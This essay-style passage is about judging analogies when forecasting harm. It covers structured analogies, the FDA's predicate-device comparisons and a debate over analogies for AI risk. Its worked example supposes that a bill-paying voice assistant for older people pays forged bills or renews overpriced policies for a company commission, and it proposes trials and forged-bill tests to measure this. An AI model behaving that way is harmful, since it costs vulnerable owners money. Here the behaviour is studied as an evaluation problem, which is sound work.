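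The list of likenesses and differences helps people see how far an analogy applies. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought of the 1930s, when the League of Nations had failed to stop Germany, Italy and Japan from seizing territory. That comparison supported driving the invaders back over the border. But Truman then sent his troops into North Korea, China entered the war, and the fighting lasted until 1953. Neustadt and May approved of the decision to drive the invaders back, but they thought a list might have dissuaded Truman from going into North Korea, because nobody had expected the League to do more than restore the old borders.

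The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* describes a one-page version of May's method. The user writes the analogy at the top of the page, draws a line down the middle, and lists similarities on one side and differences on the other. May advised anyone who couldn't think of three of each to consult a historian.

Filling in the sheet does not guarantee an honest answer. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent President Johnson a memorandum on whether France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a useful analogy for the American war. He found many differences and almost no similarities. For example, the French public had turned against its war, while American voters had just elected Johnson by a wide margin. But Bundy compared America near the start of its war with France at the end of its own. He would have found more similarities with France in 1950. Someone defending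 a companion app could make the same mistake by comparing a user's first month with a smoker's twentieth year.

The sheet also doesn't produce a probability. Graham Allison, who co-wrote the manifesto, compared today's China and United States with the Europe of 1914 and found seven similarities and seven differences. He concluded that war in the next decade was more likely than he had thought, but still unlikely. His research team also counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Both results could be right, since a war could come after the next decade, but someone who saw only the count would be much more alarmed.

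*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes two further checks that Neustadt and May recommended. One is to ask people what odds they would give on the outcome they expect. The other, "Alexander's question", is to ask what new evidence would change their minds. It is named after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who raised it in 1976 on a committee advising the American government about swine flu.

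There is little evidence that these methods improve decisions. *Thinking in Time* relies on case histories whose outcomes its authors knew when they chose them. Their main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy's advisers argued over whether a surprise air strike would be too much like Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and Kennedy decided against one. The crisis might have ended peacefully without that argument. According to *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a reader's summary of *Thinking in Time*, former students said the most useful technique they had learned was tracing an organisation's history, which has little to do with analogies.

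### Structured analogies

Forecasters have tested a similar procedure. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, wanted to stop experts from settling on the first past case that supported their view. Their 2004 working paper on the same research gives the example of American officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, relying on the record of a single port, Milford Haven in Wales. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

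The procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the new situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many past cases as they can.
4. The expert notes likenesses and differences, rates each case's similarity to the new one from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the list that best matches what happened in that case.
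5. The administrator applies a fixed rule to produce a forecast. In the study, the rule was to take the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar.

For instance, one expert considering a hostile bid for a telephone company listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover, which was rated highest, matched the outcome in which the bidder succeeds at about its original price, so that outcome became the forecast.

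Green and Armstrong tried the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary.

| Source of the forecast | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
| Expert listed only one case | 38% |
| Expert listed two or more cases | 56% |
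| Expert listed two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts who listed only one case were not much more accurate than those who used unaided judgment. Specialists with at least five years of experience in conflict management were slightly less accurate than the others, and experts who discussed the problem with colleagues were no more accurate than those who worked alone.

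These results come with several cautions. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and in the nurses' dispute unaided judgment did better (73 per cent against 57). The researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random, and they counted experts who could think of no similar case as "unaided". People who can recall several cases may also know more about the subject. The 60 per cent figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Every conflict also had a short list of possible endings, whereas people disagree about what counts as harm from a chatbot.

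### Weighting many cases by similarity

Green and Armstrong's rule uses only the closest case each expert lists. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested methods that use many cases. In a study of private-equity investments, a reference class of similar cases worked better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In a study of film revenues, they used a reference class and took into account how similar each film in it was to the new one. Their forecasts were better than those from regression models, which predict an outcome from measured features of each case.

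The simplest forecast of this kind is an average in which the closer cases count for more:

forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here y is the outcome of each past case, and s is its similarity to the new one.

In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo says that he and Camerer needed only a film's poster and a one- or two-line description to forecast its box office. They obtained ratings of its similarity to a reference class of 40 other films. People choose films partly by their posters and descriptions, so in this case surface features are close to the cause of the outcome, which helps explain why superficial likenesses were enough.

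The similarity ratings can matter as much as the choice of class. The earlier example of the talking bear used invented rates of harm of 5 per cent for soft toys, 30 per cent for connected devices and 60 per cent for companion apps. Someone who goes by appearance might rate their similarity to the bear at 8, 5 and 2, which gives a forecast of 21 per cent. Someone who goes by behaviour might rate them at 2, 5 and 8 and get 43 per cent. The two can use the formula to see where they disagree, but they still have to work out which similarities affect the harm.

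Green and Armstrong also tried combining all of their experts' cases, but the results were worse. Choosing the outcome with the highest total similarity was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the closest case alone. This may be because their experts supplied only about two cases per forecast, and one poor match affects the result more among two cases than among 40.

### How the FDA compares medical devices

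The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a formal comparison to assess most of the new medical devices it reviews. To sell a device under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, a manufacturer must show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. About 98 per cent of devices that need review before sale reach the market this way, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. The riskiest devices instead need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective.

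Congress set up this system in 1976. FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program* quotes a House committee's explanation that equivalent devices need not be identical, but that serving the same purpose is not enough. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* now sets out the comparison as a series of questions:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, they are not equivalent.
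3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as design, materials and energy source? If so, they are equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, the devices are not equivalent.
5. If they don't, has the company tested the effects of the differences by acceptable methods, and do the results show equivalence?

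This procedure is more careful than most everyday comparisons. Its conclusion is specific, and reviewers judge differences by their effect on safety instead of counting them. But they compare the new device with its predicate rather than with an independent standard. As *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out, equivalence shows only that the new device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as the old one. If the predicate is dangerous, the new device may be too. In Bartha's terms, the procedure assumes the link between the predicate's features and safety.

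Most AI medical devices also take this route. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA authorised 168 devices using machine learning in 2024 and cleared 159 of them through 510(k). About three-quarters of the 168 were for radiology. Companies relied on 141 different devices as their main predicates, and 50 of these did not use machine learning.

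A comparison with older software can be informative if, for example, a company tests both programs on the same scans. It is less informative about problems that only the newer program has, such as poor performance on patients unlike those in its training data. Only 26 of the 168 public summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity. Companies also have a reason to look for a predicate even when none fits well, because the median review took 151 days under 510(k) and 372 under De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with no predicate.

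### Drift and recalled predicates

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences add up. If each new device kept 95 per cent of its predecessor's features, about 60 per cent of the original features would remain after ten clearances, although no reviewer would have seen a change of more than 5 per cent. *Identification of predicate creep* attributes much of this drift to vague terms. The FDA never clearly defined "intended use", so reviewers applied the term inconsistently, and over time they cleared heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established ones.

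These chains can be long. In 2008, the FDA cleared an artificial hip called the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it two years later because too many patients needed a second operation. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg later traced its chain back through 95 devices and more than five decades.

Arguments about chatbots can drift in a similar way. Someone compares chatbots to social media, which earlier critics compared to television, which critics before them compared to radio. Each comparison may be reasonable, but anyone who wants to draw a lesson from radio should compare it with chatbots directly.

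Companies may even use recalled devices as predicates. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), by Kushal Kadakia, Harlan Krumholz and colleagues, examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the most serious category, for devices likely to cause serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44 per cent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

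That percentage means little without a comparison group, just as Wertham learned little from meeting young offenders who read comics. The researchers therefore also compared devices descended from recalled predicates with matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

Alexander Everhart and colleagues' *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. According to MedTech Dive, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81 per cent more likely than average to be recalled. Devices with older predicates had fewer recalls, perhaps because an older device has had more time to show its faults. The National Law Review's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on the Evaluation of 510(k)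 Substantial Equivalence* explains that companies may also cite several predicates, for example to combine features from each. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) reports that devices with several predicates also had more recalls, which may mean that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

Neither study proves that devices inherit faults from their predicates. A careless company might use its own recalled device as a predicate and make the new one just as carelessly. The absolute risk is also low. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* puts the chance of a Class I recall within nine years at 0.9 per cent for 510(k) devices, so 6.4 times that would be about 6 per cent. Devices with full premarket approval had a higher rate (5.8 per cent), but they are generally riskier products, so the difference doesn't show that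 comparison is a better safeguard than direct evidence.

The FDA responded in 2023 with nonbinding draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*. According to Lockwood's summary in *FDA new guidance for predicate devices*, the draft says companies should choose predicates that have performed at least as well as expected and have had no design-related recall. A later FDA agenda still lists the guidance as "Under Construction".

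### Should people drop analogies altogether?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies to debate it. His main complaint is that people choose analogies that support their view, when one that supports the opposite view is usually available. For example, one researcher had repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why a golden retriever wouldn't be just as good a comparison. He thinks the chimpanzee comparison shows that disaster is possible but not that it is likely, and that it gives people a vivid but unjustified picture of how AI works. He would prefer detailed arguments about the systems themselves.

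Golden retrievers are gentle largely because breeders selected gentle dogs for many generations, and nobody has done this with chimpanzees. Someone deciding which animal is the better comparison for an AI would therefore want to know what traits developers select for when they train it, and how well they can check that the AI has those traits. These questions shift the argument to the mechanism, as Barnett recommends, although comparing the animals helped to identify it.

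Barnett had called his own expectations a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One critic replied that this also relied on analogies, which Barnett hadn't stated. When an analogy is stated openly, opponents can at least see what to criticize.

Analogies can also count as evidence if the person using them covers the whole class instead of picking a favourable member. The share of animals that have injured their keepers, across every species that people raise, would be a base rate, whereas one chimpanzee attack is an anecdote. Even then, people could still argue over which reference class to use. An analogy can also suggest what to test, as the comparison with morphine did for Schaumann when he saw the mice curl their tails.

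Barnett's advice works best when people can examine the mechanism directly. If engineers want to know whether an AI assistant will pay a forged bill, they can send it one, and a comparison wouldn't add much. Whether an elderly man will stop reading his bank statements because he has grown fond of the assistant is harder to predict, because it depends on him as well as on the software. A comparison with a human helper may be useful here, since people know far more about trusted helpers than about trusted software.

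### A voice assistant that pays the bills

Suppose a company plans to sell a voice assistant to older people who live alone. It chats with its owner every day, remembers what they say and pays their bills from their bank account. Critics compare it to a dishonest carer who wins a client's trust and then steals from them. A regulator could check this comparison in six steps:

1. Name the conclusion.
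2. Find the causal link in the source, and look for its counterpart in the target.
3. List the differences, and pick out those that affect the cause.
4. Add at least one rival source.
5. Write down what each source predicts.
6. Measure.

The conclusion "It will exploit people" is too vague to check. A better one is that, over a year, owners will lose more money to theft, fraud and mistakes than similar people who pay their bills in the usual way. Whether the assistant makes people lonelier is a separate question and needs its own comparison. At this point the regulator can also sort the facts into those that are known, unclear or only presumed. Suppose it knows that the assistant can pay up to £500 without asking, but not how many owners have a relative who can see the account. The critics only presume that owners who like the assistant will stop checking what it pays.

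A dishonest carer succeeds because the client trusts them and has stopped checking the account, nobody else checks it, and the carer wants the money. Most of these conditions could also hold for the assistant. It has access to the account, daily conversation may build trust, and an owner who lives alone may have nobody else to check. But the assistant has no use for the money, so the argument fails unless somebody else could profit through the assistant. A fraudster could do so by sending a forged bill, and the company could if it earns a commission whenever the assistant renews an overpriced insurance policy.

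To avoid repeating the Bundy memorandum's mistake, the regulator could ask a supporter and a critic of the product to list the differences separately, and to consider the product's second year as well as its first week. Some differences are irrelevant, such as the assistant's lack of a face. Others affect the cause of losses. The assistant keeps a record of every payment, which makes losses easier to trace. It also runs the same software in every home, so a trick that works on one assistant could work on 50,000 in an afternoon. A dishonest carer can rob only a few clients.

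An obvious rival source is direct debit, which lets a company collect regular payments from a customer's account. It also pays bills for people who have stopped checking, but the typical loss is an overcharge or a forgotten subscription. George and Bennett describe a research method meant to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single historical analogy. Researchers who use it ask the same questions about every case. The regulator might ask who gains from a wrong payment, who could notice it and how soon. If time allows, the regulator could also use Green and Armstrong's procedure and ask fraud investigators and care agency managers to suggest their own cases.

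The two sources make different predictions.

| | Dishonest carer | Direct debit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of losses | A few owners lose a lot | Many owners lose a little |
| Timing | Losses grow as trust builds | Losses start early and stay level |
| Effect of conversation | Owners who chat more check less and lose more | None |
| Best remedy | A second person who can see the account | A regular list of payments to review |

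The regulator should also answer Alexander's question in advance by writing down which results would lead it to require, say, a relative's approval for large payments.

The prediction about conversation is the easiest to test because the company can switch conversation on and off. It could randomly assign 2,000 volunteers to four equal groups, with an assistant that chats and pays, only pays, only chats, or only gives reminders. If the direct debit is the better comparison, people whose assistant chats and pays should lose about as much money as people whose assistant only pays. If the carer is the better comparison, the first group should lose more and look at their statements less often. Testing the combination matters because conversation and payment could each be harmless alone but harmful together, which is also why devices with several predicates deserve extra attention.

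A trial of this size could easily miss the worst losses. If one owner in 1,000 lost their savings each year, there would be about a 61 per cent chance that none of the 500 people with the full version lost theirs. Testers could look for the danger directly by sending the assistant forged bills. If it refused all of 1,000 forged bills, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would pay fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar ones. But if 50,000 owners each received two forged bills a year, that rate could still lead to up to about 300 payments to fraudsters a year.

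The regulator should therefore keep counting losses after the assistant goes on sale. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues at Yale on 193 high-risk medical devices. Most of what regulators knew before approval had no significant association with later recalls. The devices had gone through full premarket approval, so even direct evidence from before sale can be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

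### Tested steps and untested advice

Nobody appears to have tested these six steps together. Adding a rival source has the most support, because experts in Green and Armstrong's study did better with several cases than with one, and a larger set of cases also worked better in the private-equity study. Neither study was about consumer product safety.

Some evidence supports writing predictions down and sticking to them. After Green and Armstrong's experts had rated their cases, they also made their own forecasts, and 42 per cent were correct, slightly fewer than with the fixed rule. When the experts contradicted the outcomes of their own cases, they were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time. This difference is large, but it is based on only 22 forecasts.

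Thinking explicitly about how a past case relates to the present one may also help. In 1994 Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people to estimate how long they would take to finish a computer assignment. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less over-optimistic, especially if they described how the tasks related to the assignment. People who gave this description were twice as likely as the others to finish within their estimate.

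There is less evidence for the other advice about analogies. Green and Armstrong's experts listed likenesses and differences, but nobody compared them with experts who skipped that step. Clement and Gentner showed that people prefer analogies with a shared cause, but did not show that telling people to look for one makes them better at predicting harm. The case for looking for a shared cause, and for naming the conclusion first, is based on logic rather than experiments. Measurement is better supported, because randomised trials have a long record of separating causes from coincidences.

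The untested steps take little time. Green and Armstrong's experts, working alone, took a median of 30 minutes per conflict. A bigger risk than wasted time is that a completed form makes a weak comparison look authoritative, as Bundy's nine pages may have done.
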